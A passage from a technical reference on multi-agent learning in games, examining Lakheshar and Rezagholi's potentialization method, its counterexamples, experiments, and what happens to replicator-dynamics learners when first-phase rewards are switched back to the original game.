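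Raising the bonus at AA changes the mixture of components gradually, but behaviour changes abruptly when the bonus passes 2. If the bonus is $b$, the column agent gains $2 - b$ by leaving AA. The orbits stay closed for every bonus below 2. Above 2, A is always the column agent's better action, and the row agent does best to match it. All paths then lead to AA if both agents start with some chance of playing each action.

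The underlying difficulty is that the agents respond to both components at once. At any given moment, the replicator equation does add up: the agents' rate of change is the sum of the rates that the two components would produce separately. But each component also moves the agents to a place where the other has a different effect. Let $g_{ik}$ be the advantage of action $k$ for agent $i$ in the potential component, and $c_{ik}$ its advantage in the harmonic component. Then

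$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_i \sum_k \pi_{ik}\, g_{ik}\,(g_{ik} + c_{ik}), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = -\sum_i \sum_k g_{ik}.$$

Without the harmonic component, the first expression is a sum of squares, so $\Phi$ can only rise, but adding that component allows $\Phi$ to fall too. Similarly, $E$ stays constant only as long as the potential component is absent, and can change once it is added. The proofs of convergence and recurrence therefore both fail for the mixture. Cheung and Tao's $C$ for the whole game is the sum of its values for their two parts, but it measures how quickly nearby starting points separate and doesn't identify where the agents end up.

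Legacci and colleagues simulated one such mixture, with three agents and two actions each, and varied the weight on its two components. The agents' strategies moved periodically when the game was purely harmonic, and reached an equilibrium in which no agent randomised when it was purely a potential game. In between, the recurrence broke down as the potential component grew. Legacci and colleagues had no theorem for these intermediate games and left them as an open problem.

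## How does potentialization build the first-phase rewards?

Potentialization finds the cycles in a game, removes every incentive on them, and builds a potential from what is left. It does not split the game into components. Lakheshar and Rezagholi built the procedure from standard graph algorithms, so you can work through all of it by hand in a small game.

### From deviations to a potential

The procedure starts from the same kind of graph as the decomposition, in which each joint action is a point and each link is a change by one agent, but here the links have a direction. A link leads from $a$ to $b$ if the agent that moves does not lose by moving, and its weight is that agent's gain. If the agent is indifferent, there is a link of weight zero in each direction.

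The algorithm next merges joint actions into groups. Two joint actions belong to the same group, called a strongly connected component, if the agents can get from either one to the other by following links. A joint action that lies on no cycle is a group of its own. Any change inside a group that brings a gain is part of a weak improvement cycle, which rules out an ordinal potential. The algorithm removes these cycles by treating each group as a single point. If several links lead from group $K$ to group $C$, it keeps only the largest gain, written $w(K,C)$.

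The merged graph has no cycles, since any groups on a common cycle would already have been one group. The algorithm can therefore list the groups so that every link points forward in the list. It then works through the list and assigns each group the potential

$$\Phi(C) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if no link leads to } C,\\ \max_K \big[\Phi(K) + w(K,C)\big] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the first phase, every agent receives $\Phi(a)$ as its reward for the joint action $a$.

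The game from the previous section has rewards of 8 and 2 at AA, 8 and 8 at AB, 2 and 2 at BA, and 12 and 10 at BB. It has no cycle, so nothing merges. BA gets 0 because no link leads to it. The row agent gains 6 by moving from BA to AA, so AA gets 6. The column agent gains 6 by moving from AA to AB, so AB gets 12. Two links lead to BB. The row agent gains 4 by moving there from AB, for a sum of 12 + 4 = 16, and the column agent gains 8 by moving there from BA, for a sum of 0 + 8 = 8. BB gets the larger sum, 16.

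Incentives can change a lot in size even without a cycle. For example, the column agent's gain between BA and BB grew from 8 to 16. Lakheshar and Rezagholi accept this because they want every link between groups to raise the shared reward by at least the original gain, and their $\Phi$ is the smallest function (starting from zero) that meets this condition. They expect this to speed up learning, because all agents benefit at once from a change that one of them would eventually have made anyway.

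### A coordination game

Lakheshar and Rezagholi illustrate merging with a game in which two agents each choose among three actions:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Row: C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The agents are in equilibrium whenever they choose the same action, and both prefer AA to BB and BB to CC. Only AA is a strict equilibrium. An agent that switches away from AA while the other stays loses 3, so no link leads out of AA, and AA forms its own group.

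The other eight joint actions all merge. The row agent is indifferent between AB and BB, since it gets 2 at both. The column agent is indifferent between BB and BA, the row agent between BA and CA, the column agent between CA and CC, the row agent between CC and AC, and the column agent between AC and AB. These moves form a loop of six joint actions. BC and CB join the loop because an agent can move to either one from CC without losing anything, and from each of them an agent gains 2 by moving to BB. Because these gains lie on a cycle, the game has no ordinal potential.

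The merged graph has two points. Every link into AA is worth 3, so the new game gives both agents a reward of 3 at AA and 0 everywhere else. AA, BB and CC are still equilibria, but now BC and CB are too. In the original game, the column agent would have gained 2 by leaving BC.

Under the replicator equation, potentialization does not help the agents learn in this game. They reach AA under both the original and the new rewards from any start at which both give A some probability, so the two extra equilibria in the new game do no harm. But they can never approach AA faster under the new rewards, because potentialization removes the incentive to prefer A to C when the other agent plays B. In the original game, the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's probabilities of A and C grows at a rate of $3x_A + 2x_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the other agent's probabilities of A and B. In the new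 game, the rate is only $3x_A$. For A against B, the rate is $3x_A$ in both games.

The merging in this example happens only because agents move when they are indifferent. If they moved only for a strict gain, they would stop at an equilibrium whatever order they moved in.

### The cost of building the graph

Each step takes time proportional to the number of joint actions plus the number of links. With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, there are $k^n$ joint actions, and Lakheshar and Rezagholi state that the computation for the whole algorithm grows like $k^n$. They acknowledge that this seriously limits the number of agents it can handle.

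They undercount the links, however. Their bound is $k^2n$, which allows at most 200 in a game with two agents and ten actions each. The right count of pairs of joint actions that differ in one agent's action appears in a paper on learning in random games by Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*. With equal numbers of actions it is

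$$\frac{n(k-1)k^n}{2},$$

or 900 for that game. The factor $k^n$ still dominates, so the correction hardly changes the practical picture. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions and 2.25 million links, which a laptop can handle. Ten such agents have ten billion joint actions and 450 billion links.

Potentialization also requires the designer to know every agent's reward at every joint action before training begins. This requirement is more awkward, because reinforcement learning is mostly used when nobody has such a table, and it is an obstacle to the extension to Markov games that Lakheshar and Rezagholi suggest. A designer who has the table can also use the graph to find the strict equilibria, which are the joint actions that no link leaves, and could then program the agents to play the best one. For games small enough to potentialize, faster learning is therefore useful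 only if there is another reason to make the agents learn.

### What survives and what disappears

Lakheshar and Rezagholi prove that every strict equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of the new one. The two games in fact have exactly the same strict equilibria, which is a slightly stronger result. Every link into a strict equilibrium brings a gain and none leads out, so $\Phi$ is higher there than at any neighbouring joint action, and the equilibrium stays strict. Conversely, if a joint action is not a strict equilibrium of the original game, some agent can leave it without losing. $\Phi$ never falls along such a link, so the agent can also leave it without losing in the new game. This is the best feature of the method, because strict equilibria are the ones that attract nearby learners.

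Potentialization removes every incentive within a group of joint actions. It turns matching pennies into a game where the reward is always zero. It does the same to the earlier mixture of matching pennies with a bonus of 0.5, because all four of its joint actions lie on one improvement cycle. Any behaviour is an equilibrium in such a game, so agents trained on it learn nothing.

In a large game with unrelated rewards, most of the game is likely to be flat. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) study random games in which no agent is ever indifferent. They draw a link only where an agent switches to its best reply, and show that if there are many agents relative to the number of actions, almost all joint actions belong to one giant group. Potentialization also includes links for smaller improvements, and these extra links can merge groups but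 can't split them. Such a game therefore becomes a plateau with a peak at each strict equilibrium, plus some joint actions below the plateau that the agents can leave but not re-enter.

The plateau only roughly describes what a learner can achieve in these games. Johnston and colleagues also show that, among random games with an equilibrium in non-random actions, nearly all have a path of best replies from every non-equilibrium joint action to every such equilibrium. Agents that each make their best reply with some fixed probability, and otherwise keep their current action, will eventually follow one of these paths to an equilibrium and stop. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games with many actions. With three agents, the share of games with an equilibrium that lack such paths approaches about 1.3%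 as the number of actions grows. With two agents, best replies alone usually fail, but in nearly all games agents can reach an equilibrium through improving moves that need not be best replies. These results don't establish how long the agents take, which could be very long. Still, agents can usually escape a cycle in these games, and potentialization removes the directions that lead to cycles.

One could keep those directions. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, studies functions called weak potentials, which have to rise along at least one improving move from every joint action that is not an equilibrium, though not along all of them. A game has a weak potential exactly when some path of improving moves leads from every joint action to an equilibrium. A simple one is

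$$P(a) = -(\text{the fewest improving moves from } a \text{ to an equilibrium}).$$

Milchtaich does not propose using $P$ as a reward. If a designer gave $P$ to every agent, the new game would have exactly the same equilibria in non-random actions as the original, and no plateau would keep the agents from reaching an equilibrium.

It would have its own drawbacks. An agent could now lose reward by making a change that benefited it under the original rewards, if the change led away from the nearest equilibrium. $P$ also doesn't depend on how good an equilibrium is. In the coordination game above, it equals 0 at AA, BB and CC and −1 everywhere else, which makes all three equilibria strict. Agents that started near CC would stay there and get 1 each under the original rewards. Flattening happens to work better in that game, because potentialization sends those agents to AA, where they get 3 each.

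### Flattening a preference or reversing it

The least-squares projection in the previous section gives the closest exact potential game, which keeps more numerical information. Candogan and colleagues give an example with three drivers and two roads. The first driver wants to be alone and loses 2 for each other driver on its road. The second wants to avoid the third and loses 1 if they share a road. The third wants to follow the second and gains 1 if they share a road.

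The second and third drivers chase each other in a cycle, and there is one such cycle for each road the first driver can take. When the second and third drivers are on different roads, the first driver is indifferent between the roads, which joins the two cycles. All eight joint actions therefore merge, and potentialization makes every reward zero. This removes the first driver's incentive to leave a road it shares with both of the others, even though that incentive is strong (a gain of 4) and has little to do with the chase.

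The projection keeps half of this incentive. Its potential is −1 when all three drivers share a road, 1 when the first driver is alone, and 0 otherwise. But it reverses a preference on four of the twelve links. Suppose the first driver is alone and the other two share the other road. In the original game, the second driver would gain 1 by moving away from the third. Under the projection, this move lowers its reward by 1 because the first driver would no longer be alone.

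Lakheshar and Rezagholi consider it an advantage that their method avoids "forcing players to act contrary to their preferences". That is a reasonable goal for a burn-in phase, since a reversed preference trains agents to do something that the original rewards will penalise. But making players indifferent is better than reversing their preferences only if enough incentives remain to make the first phase worthwhile, and in this example none remain.

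### Two claims that fail

Two statements in Lakheshar and Rezagholi's paper turn out to be wrong. The checks that follow are this reference's own.

One concerns strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if another action earns the agent more whatever the others do, so a sensible learner should drop it. Lakheshar and Rezagholi state that an equilibrium of the potentialized game never contains an action that was strictly dominated in the original game. Here is a counterexample:

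| | Column: y | Column: z |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: P** | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row: Q** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row: R** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row agent always earns exactly 1 more from P than from Q, so P strictly dominates Q. The agents can improve their way round a loop from Py to Ry, Rz, Qz, Pz and back to Py. The row agent makes the moves from Py to Ry, from Rz to Qz and from Qz to Pz, and the column agent makes the other two. These five joint actions merge. No link leads to Qy, which gets a potential of 0. The largest gain from Qy is 2, for the row agent's move to Ry, so the merged group gets 2:

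| | Column: y | Column: z |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: P** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: Q** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: R** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

No agent can do better than 2, so Qz is an equilibrium even though it contains the dominated action Q. The paper's proof assumes that $\Phi$ rises along every link by at least the agent's original gain, but this holds only for links between groups. Qz and Pz are in the same group, and the row agent, which originally gained 1 by moving from Qz to Pz, now gains nothing.

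Learners can actually end up there. Let $p$ be the probability of Q and $q$ the probability of y. Under the replicator equation for the new game,

$$\dot p = -2p(1-p)q, \qquad \dot q = -2q(1-q)p,$$

so the ratio $(1-p)/(1-q)$ never changes. If the agents start at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$, the column agent gives up y before the row agent gives up Q. The ratio is 0.625, and the agents settle with $q = 0$ and $p = 0.375$. In the original game, the row agent would have abandoned Q completely, because the replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated actions.

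A weaker version of the claim holds. In the new game, a dominated action never earns more than the action that dominated it in the original game, because the link between them always points the same way. The strict equilibria of the new game contain no dominated actions, because they are also strict equilibria of the original game.

The other faulty claim is about how much reward the agents can lose. Lakheshar and Rezagholi consider a game like matching pennies in which the row agent gets $h > 1$ if both agents choose their first action:

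$$\begin{bmatrix} h, 0 & 0, 1 \\ 0, 1 & 1, 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Potentialization sets all rewards to zero, so the agents might do anything. At the original equilibrium, their average total reward is $1 + (h-1)/(2+2h)$. If they instead settle on an outcome that pays a total of 1, they lose $(h-1)/(2+2h)$. This loss is always less than one half, because $h-1$ is less than half of $2+2h$, although Lakheshar and Rezagholi write that it "can be arbitrarily large, depending on h". The loss is 1/6 for $h = 2$ and about 0.41 for $h = 10$. If both agents choose at random with equal probability, their average total is $(h+3)/4$, which is higher than at the equilibrium for every $h > 1$.

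Their broader point, that large losses are possible, is still correct. Take the counterexample with P, Q and R and subtract a large number $M$ from the column agent's reward whenever the row agent plays Q. This doesn't change what either agent gains by switching actions, so potentialization produces the same new game as before, with an equilibrium at Qz. Under the original rewards, the agents get a total of $3 - M$ at Qz. At the original equilibrium, the row agent never plays Q, so the total is 17/6 for any $M$.

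### What the experiments measured

Lakheshar and Rezagholi generated 1,000 random games with two agents and ten actions each, and 1,000 with three agents and four actions each. They drew every reward independently from the whole numbers between 1 and the number of joint actions (100 or 64), then rescaled each game's rewards to run from 0 to 1. For each game, they simulated the replicator equation on the potentialized version until it converged or reached 100,000 steps. They counted a run as converged once no agent's probabilities had changed by more than a billionth in a step for 1,000 steps in a row. They also simulated the original game and evaluated both sets of behaviour under the original rewards:

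| | Two agents, ten actions | Three agents, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Converged, potentialized** | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| **Converged, original** | 8.6% | 11.8% |
| **Final average reward, potentialized** | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| **Final average reward, original** | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| **Potentialized reward as share of original** | 96.4% | 98.6% |

With potentialization, the agents earned 1% to 4% less reward and converged about ten times as often. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each original run was limited to the number of steps its potentialized version had needed. Lakheshar and Rezagholi set this limit because some original games would never converge, but it means that a game that needed slightly longer counts as a failure.

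The rule is especially strict when potentialization flattens a game completely. The agents then never move, so the potentialized run meets the criterion after its first 1,000 steps. The original run stops there too, so it can pass only if its agents have also hardly moved.

Rescaling gives the potentialized games a further advantage. Near a strict equilibrium, the probability of an inferior action shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its reward and the best one. In the random games with ten actions, an agent's best reward exceeds its next best by about 0.09 on average. If the potentialized game is a plateau with one peak, rescaling makes this difference 1. If two runs were heading for the same equilibrium, the potentialized one would then complete the final convergence to a billionth about ten times as fast. The agents in the original game may already be playing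 the equilibrium almost all the time when the simulation stops.

The original runs ended with rewards of 0.79 and 0.69, while agents acting at random would average 0.5. This suggests that many of the agents had learned something useful.

Experiments by Bichler and colleagues give a better idea of how often learners settle in unaltered random games. They define a game's potentialness as

$$\frac{\lVert X_{\text{pot}} \rVert}{\lVert X_{\text{pot}} \rVert + \lVert X_{\text{harm}} \rVert},$$

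where $X_{\text{pot}}$ and $X_{\text{harm}}$ are the gains in its potential and harmonic components, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. It is 1 for an exact potential game and 0 for a harmonic one. They drew a million random games of each size and ran a version of multiplicative weights, with step sizes that shrank over time, for up to 2,000 steps. Among games with a strict equilibrium, learning rarely converged if potentialness was below 0.4, and mostly converged if it was above 0.6.

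Counting dimensions as in the previous section gives a typical potentialness of about 0.52 for random games with two agents and ten actions, and 0.47 for three agents and four actions. Lakheshar and Rezagholi's games therefore fall in the middle of the range, where convergence is neither rare nor typical. The two sets of results can't be compared directly because the learning rules and criteria differ, but they suggest that the 8.6% and 11.8% are due in large part to the stopping rule.

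The high convergence rates of the potentialized games include many runs that did not reach a strict equilibrium. For rewards drawn in this way, about 63% of two-agent games have a strict equilibrium, and the other 37% have none, even after potentialization. Since 96.6% of the potentialized runs converged, roughly a third of all the games must have converged to something else, most likely a point on a plateau, where an agent stops because moving would not increase its reward.

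A rough calculation supports this reading. Suppose that the agents reach a strict equilibrium whenever there is one, and otherwise do no better than at random. At a strict equilibrium in these games, each agent gets about 0.91 on average, so the overall average should be $0.63 \times 0.91 + 0.37 \times 0.5$, or about 0.76, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation for three agents gives about 0.69, against a reported 0.68. If this is what happened, the small average loss obscures the fact that the agents found a good equilibrium in most games but learned almost nothing from the new rewards in the rest. Lakheshar and Rezagholi could easily check this by reporting the rewards separately for games with and without a strict equilibrium.

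Each of these runs used one set of rewards throughout, so none of them measures the effect of a burn-in. The agents in the original games started from random behaviour, and it is not known how they would have learned after a first phase. A test of the burn-in would have to restore the original rewards partway through a run, let the agents continue training, and compare them with agents trained for the same total number of steps on the original rewards alone.

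## What happens to the learners when the rewards are switched?

When the original rewards are restored, the agents start with the behaviour they learned in the first phase. They may be at a strict equilibrium of the original game, at a point that is not an equilibrium of that game, or in a region where the first-phase rewards were flat but the original rewards produce cycles. How easily they can move from there also depends on how strongly they have come to prefer some actions over others. The calculations in the examples below are this reference's own unless credited to a source.

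### How long a preference takes to undo

Dividing the replicator equation by $\pi_{ik}$ gives the rate at which $\ln \pi_{ik}$ changes. Subtracting the same expression for another action $j$ cancels the agent's average reward and leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_{ik}}{\pi_{ij}} = u_i(k,\pi_{-i}) - u_i(j,\pi_{-i}).$$

The logarithm on the left measures how strongly the agent prefers $k$ to $j$. It is 0 if both actions are equally likely and about 4.6 if $k$ is 99 times as likely. It acts as a running total of the reward differences the agent has faced. If $k$ earns $g$ more than $j$ for a time $t_1$ in the first phase, the total rises by $g t_1$. If $j$ then earns $h$ more than $k$ under the original rewards, the agent takes a time $g t_1/h$ to return to its starting preference.

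An agent can take a long time to lose a preference it learned before the switch. A reward difference of 0.5 over 20 time units produces a log-ratio of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the other action earns only 0.1 more under the original rewards, the agent needs 100 time units before it plays both equally often again.

Exploration limits the build-up. The Q-learning version of the equation, with temperature $T$, adds the term $-T\ln(\pi_{ik}/\pi_{ij})$ to the right-hand side. With a constant difference $g$, the log-ratio levels off at $g/T$, and a preference that the rewards no longer support halves every $0.69/T$ time units. A long first phase therefore does the most harm to agents that explore very little.

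### Ending at a strict equilibrium

If the first phase brings the agents close enough to a strict equilibrium of the original game, they will most likely stay there, since strict equilibria attract nearby learners. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves this for multiplicative weights and related rules, even when agents observe only the rewards they receive, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably.

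This is the best case for a burn-in, but it does not fit Lakheshar and Rezagholi's description of agents that move on to the "competitive part". At a strict equilibrium, no agent has a reason to change its strategy, so there is nothing more to learn. The burn-in has selected an equilibrium, which is worthwhile only if direct training would have taken longer or led to a worse outcome.

Direct training can indeed end somewhere worse. In the following game, two agents can play matching pennies with A and B, or choose a third action, C:

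| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −0.5 |
| **Row: B** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −0.5 |
| **Row: C** | −0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

CC is a strict equilibrium and the best outcome for both agents. Suppose each agent starts by playing C one time in ten and splits the rest almost equally between A and B. C then earns −0.25, while A and B earn about zero. Under the original rewards, both agents therefore stop playing C and keep cycling between A and B, as in matching pennies, for an average reward of zero.

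Potentialization merges the other eight joint actions because they all lie on improvement cycles. The first-phase reward is 2 at CC and 0 everywhere else. From the same start, each agent's probability of C reaches one half after about 5.1 time units. At that point, C earns 0.75 under the original rewards, and neither A nor B can earn more than 0.5. The designer can then restore the original rewards, and the agents will still reach CC and get 2 each.

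The same burn-in can also do harm. Subtracting 3 from each agent's reward whenever the other agent plays C leaves every gain from switching actions unchanged, so the first phase again leads to CC. Each agent now gets −1 there, which is less than it would have got if they had kept cycling.

### Ending at a point that is no equilibrium

Training on the potential can lead agents to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game, as in the earlier mixture of matching pennies with a bonus. The row and column agents' rewards there are 1.5 and −0.5 at AA, −1 and 1 at AB and BA, and 1 and −1 at BB. The closest exact potential $\Phi$ is 0.5 at AA and 0 elsewhere. If both agents receive $\Phi$ and start by playing A half the time, each plays A with 99% probability after about 11 time units. But under the original rewards, the column agent can gain 1.5 by switching from A to B when the row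 agent plays A.

Under the original rewards, the agents follow the closed orbits around (4/7, 4/9) described earlier. With $p$ and $q$ again the row and column agents' probabilities of A, the logarithm of the conserved product tells the orbits apart:

$$2\ln p + 1.5\ln(1-p) + 2\ln q + 2.5\ln(1-q).$$

This expression is largest at the equilibrium, where it is about −5.48. It is −5.55 at (0.5, 0.5) and −18.46 at (0.99, 0.99), so the burn-in has put the agents on a much wider orbit:

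| | Original rewards from (0.5, 0.5) | Original rewards from (0.99, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's probability of A** | 0.48 to 0.66 | 0.0005 to 0.99996 |
| **Column's probability of A** | 0.36 to 0.53 | 0.0003 to 0.998 |
| **Time for one cycle** | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| **Largest gain available to one agent** | 0.21 | 2.4 |

The agents' average rewards over a full cycle are 1/9 and 1/7 on both orbits, the same as at the equilibrium. The burn-in therefore does not lower their average rewards once the original rewards are back. But if training stops partway through a cycle, an agent on the wide orbit may be playing almost entirely the wrong action.

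Part of the trouble is that the agents unlearn at different times. After the switch, the column agent takes about 3 time units to lose its preference for A. While the column agent still mostly plays A, A remains the better action for the row agent, whose log-ratio rises from 4.6 to 10.2. The row agent begins to unlearn only after that.

A longer first phase makes this worse. Each extra time unit at AA adds about 0.5 to both log-ratios and lengthens every later cycle by about 2.1 time units. Lakheshar and Rezagholi's convergence criterion, a billionth, is far too strict for a burn-in. If the designer rescaled $\Phi$ to run from 0 to 1 and waited until the agents met that criterion, both log-ratios would be about 26 and each later cycle would last about 110 time units.

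Potentialization avoids this because it makes every reward zero in this game. The agents stay at (0.5, 0.5) during the first phase, which only takes up time, and then take the narrow orbit. With exploration, the agents eventually settle whichever first phase they had, by Kianercy and Galstyan's result for two actions each. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) give a formal proof of that result in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* and say the earlier paper stated it without one.

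Learners can recover quickly from a first phase that ends away from equilibrium. In the earlier counterexample with actions P, Q and R, potentialization left the row agent playing the dominated action Q with probability 0.375. Under the original rewards, P always earns 1 more than Q, so the odds of Q against P fall by a factor of about 150 within 5 time units. Recovery is quick because the agent had never strongly favored Q.

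### Ending in a flat region

In larger games, potentialization can give every joint action in one group the same potential while leaving incentives elsewhere. The first phase may then move agents into that group from joint actions with lower potential, but it gives them no reason to prefer one joint action in the group to another. Any such preference has to come from the original rewards.

Where those rewards lead depends partly on whether agents can leave the region. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) studies a directed graph of single-agent changes, much like the one that potentialization uses. A sink component is a group of joint actions that agents can move around in but cannot leave by such changes. Earlier work showed that every attractor of the replicator equation (a smallest region that draws in all nearby paths) contains at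 least one sink component.

A sink component does not always have an attractor of its own, so the graph alone may not show where learners can end up. Biggar and Papadimitriou construct a game with two sink components and only one attractor. This is possible because agents in a sink component can sometimes all gain by mixing in actions from outside it, which leads to behaviour that the graph does not represent. Agents may therefore leave a flat region once the original rewards return, even if the region has no exits in the graph.

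If the whole game is one group, as in matching pennies, the graph doesn't help predict what the agents will do. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) proves that every behaviour in such a game is chain recurrent, meaning that the agents can return to it by following the replicator equation with occasional, arbitrarily small nudges. For example, nothing in the model brings the agents back from the wide orbit above to the narrow one, but small errors could eventually move them between the two.

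### An abrupt or a gradual switch

A designer can also phase in the original rewards. During the transition, each agent receives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\Phi(a) + \lambda\, u_i(a),$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1. If the agents are at a joint action that is a strict equilibrium under both sets of rewards, this makes little difference. An agent's loss from deviating is a weighted average of two positive losses, so the equilibrium stays strict throughout. Strict equilibria are robust in a more general sense too, as *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) notes: they are the only Nash equilibria that survive every small change to a game's rewards.

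In the worked game, the column agent loses $0.5 - 2\lambda$ by deviating from AA, so AA stops being an equilibrium once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/4. Suppose the agents are at (0.99, 0.99) and the designer raises $\lambda$ at a constant rate over 20 time units. The column agent's preference for A grows for the first 5 units and disappears after about 16, compared with 3 after an abrupt switch. By then, the row agent's log-ratio is about 22 instead of 10. After the transition, the agents follow a cycle that takes about 39 time units, twice as long as after the abrupt switch.

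The gradual switch does worse here because the agents keep strengthening a preference for as long as the mixed rewards favour it, and agents without exploration cannot unlearn it in the meantime.

Game theorists have studied the same kind of interpolation as a way to choose between equilibria. In the tracing procedure that John Harsanyi proposed in 1975, players start in a simple game where each has a dominant strategy, given its initial beliefs about the others. The rewards then change gradually into those of the real game. In almost all games, following the equilibrium as the rewards change leads to a single equilibrium of the real game. Mathematicians call such a continuous deformation a homotopy, and they also use it to solve hard equations by starting from easy ones. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*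 (2025) extends the tracing procedure to games where any number of players move in sequence.

A gradual switch resembles this procedure, but learners may not be able to follow the path. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) explain in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that the path can double back, so following it means temporarily returning towards the starting game. They build examples of the homotopy method in which the number of reversals grows exponentially. A training schedule only moves forwards, so where the path turns back, the equilibrium the agents were tracking disappears and they have to find another.

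In the worked game, the agents can't follow the path of equilibria even though it doesn't double back. When $\lambda$ is 1/4, the path moves from AA to a point where the row agent always plays A and the column agent plays it a third of the time. It then moves smoothly to (4/7, 4/9). Agents that obey the replicator equation circle these later equilibria without getting closer to them.

Goldberg and colleagues also prove that finding the equilibrium at the end of the path is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. It is therefore at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This result concerns the worst case, and small games are often easy, but anyone looking for a quick general method for predicting where a slow switch leads is unlikely to find one.

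### When a temporary change has permanent effects

A burn-in can affect the outcome permanently only if the agents' final behaviour depends on their earlier rewards. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) shows how a regulator can use it to move the players of a game from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for all of them, by gradually introducing taxes and then gradually removing them.

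Their players choose actions with probabilities that depend on reward divided by temperature, like the Q-learners discussed earlier, so taxing away half of an agent's reward has the same effect on its behaviour at equilibrium as doubling its temperature. Work on temporary exploration is therefore also evidence about temporary reward changes, but only those that scale an agent's rewards up or down.

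In a numerical example from Yang and colleagues, the row agent gets 10 and the column agent gets 2 if both choose their first action. They get 5 and 4 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. At first, the row agent plays its first action 5% of the time and the column agent 14%. The designer then slowly raises the row agent's temperature from 1 to 5, which corresponds to an 80% tax, and slowly lowers it again. At the high temperature, only one equilibrium exists, and the agents follow it as the temperature falls. The row agent ends up playing its first action 99.7% of the time, although all the parameters are back at their original values.

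By this reference's calculation, the row agent's expected reward rises from about 4.2 to 7.3, while the column agent's falls from 3.3 to 1.5. The total is higher because the row agent gains more than the column agent loses.

The agents' total reward can also fall. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies a stag hunt in which two agents get 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. When both are hunting the stag and even one of them temporarily explores enough, both switch to hares and keep hunting them after the exploration stops. This happens because hares are the better choice against a partner who chooses at random. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a temporary increase in exploration can multiply or divide the agents' rewards by an arbitrarily large factor,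 even in potential games.

This matters for a burn-in because a designer who worries that the agents have stopped exploring may want to raise exploration at the switch. Leonardos and Piliouras also simulated a potential game with ten actions per agent and random rewards. Agents that started near different pairs of actions at first settled on different outcomes. After one round of high exploration, they all converged to the same outcome. In that game, that much exploration at the switch would have erased whatever the first phase had achieved.

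"Permanent" here applies to models without random noise. Candogan and colleagues also study agents that take turns and usually choose their best reply. The long-run frequencies of their joint actions depend only on the current rewards, so the effect of a burn-in must eventually wear off. If the agents rarely choose another action, that may take longer than any practical training run.

### What neural networks carry over

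The replicator model describes an agent only by its action probabilities. A deep reinforcement learning agent also has value estimates, network weights shaped by the first phase, and usually a store of past experience. All of these carry over after the switch unless the designer resets them.

Value estimates go out of date unevenly. For example, the column agent at AA could be a simple Q-learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. At the end of the first phase, its estimates are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Under the original rewards, the reward for A at AA is −0.5, so after 7 plays the estimate for A is below zero and the agent starts to prefer B. It changes its preference much sooner than the replicator model suggests for a long burn-in.

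An agent is much slower to notice that an action it no longer uses has become better. If its estimates for two actions differ by 1 and its temperature is 0.1, it tries the one with the lower estimate about once in 22,000 plays. It gathers so little evidence about that action that an outdated low estimate can last a long time. One remedy, used in work on reward randomization, is to refit the estimates to the original rewards before letting the agent's behaviour change.

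The clearest recent evidence on changing rewards in the middle of training comes from single agents. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) first train a simulated robot on its main task, then add rewards for qualities such as smooth movement. Compared with training on the full reward from the start, this raises the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% in four manipulation tasks when the added terms have a weight of a quarter, and from 52.4% to 65.8% in a mobile robot environment.

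Freitag and colleagues expect an abrupt switch to cause large shifts in the value estimates, which could destabilise the agent's behaviour, so they also test linear and cosine transitions. But they suggest that their agents may tolerate a fairly sudden change, because the first reward is part of the final one and the two partly favour the same behaviour. Agents may not tolerate a sudden change if they first train on a potential game that reverses some of their original preferences.

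Training on rewards in stages can fail even with a single agent. With an earlier version of the method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), the policy sometimes succeeded in the first phase and then deteriorated in the second.

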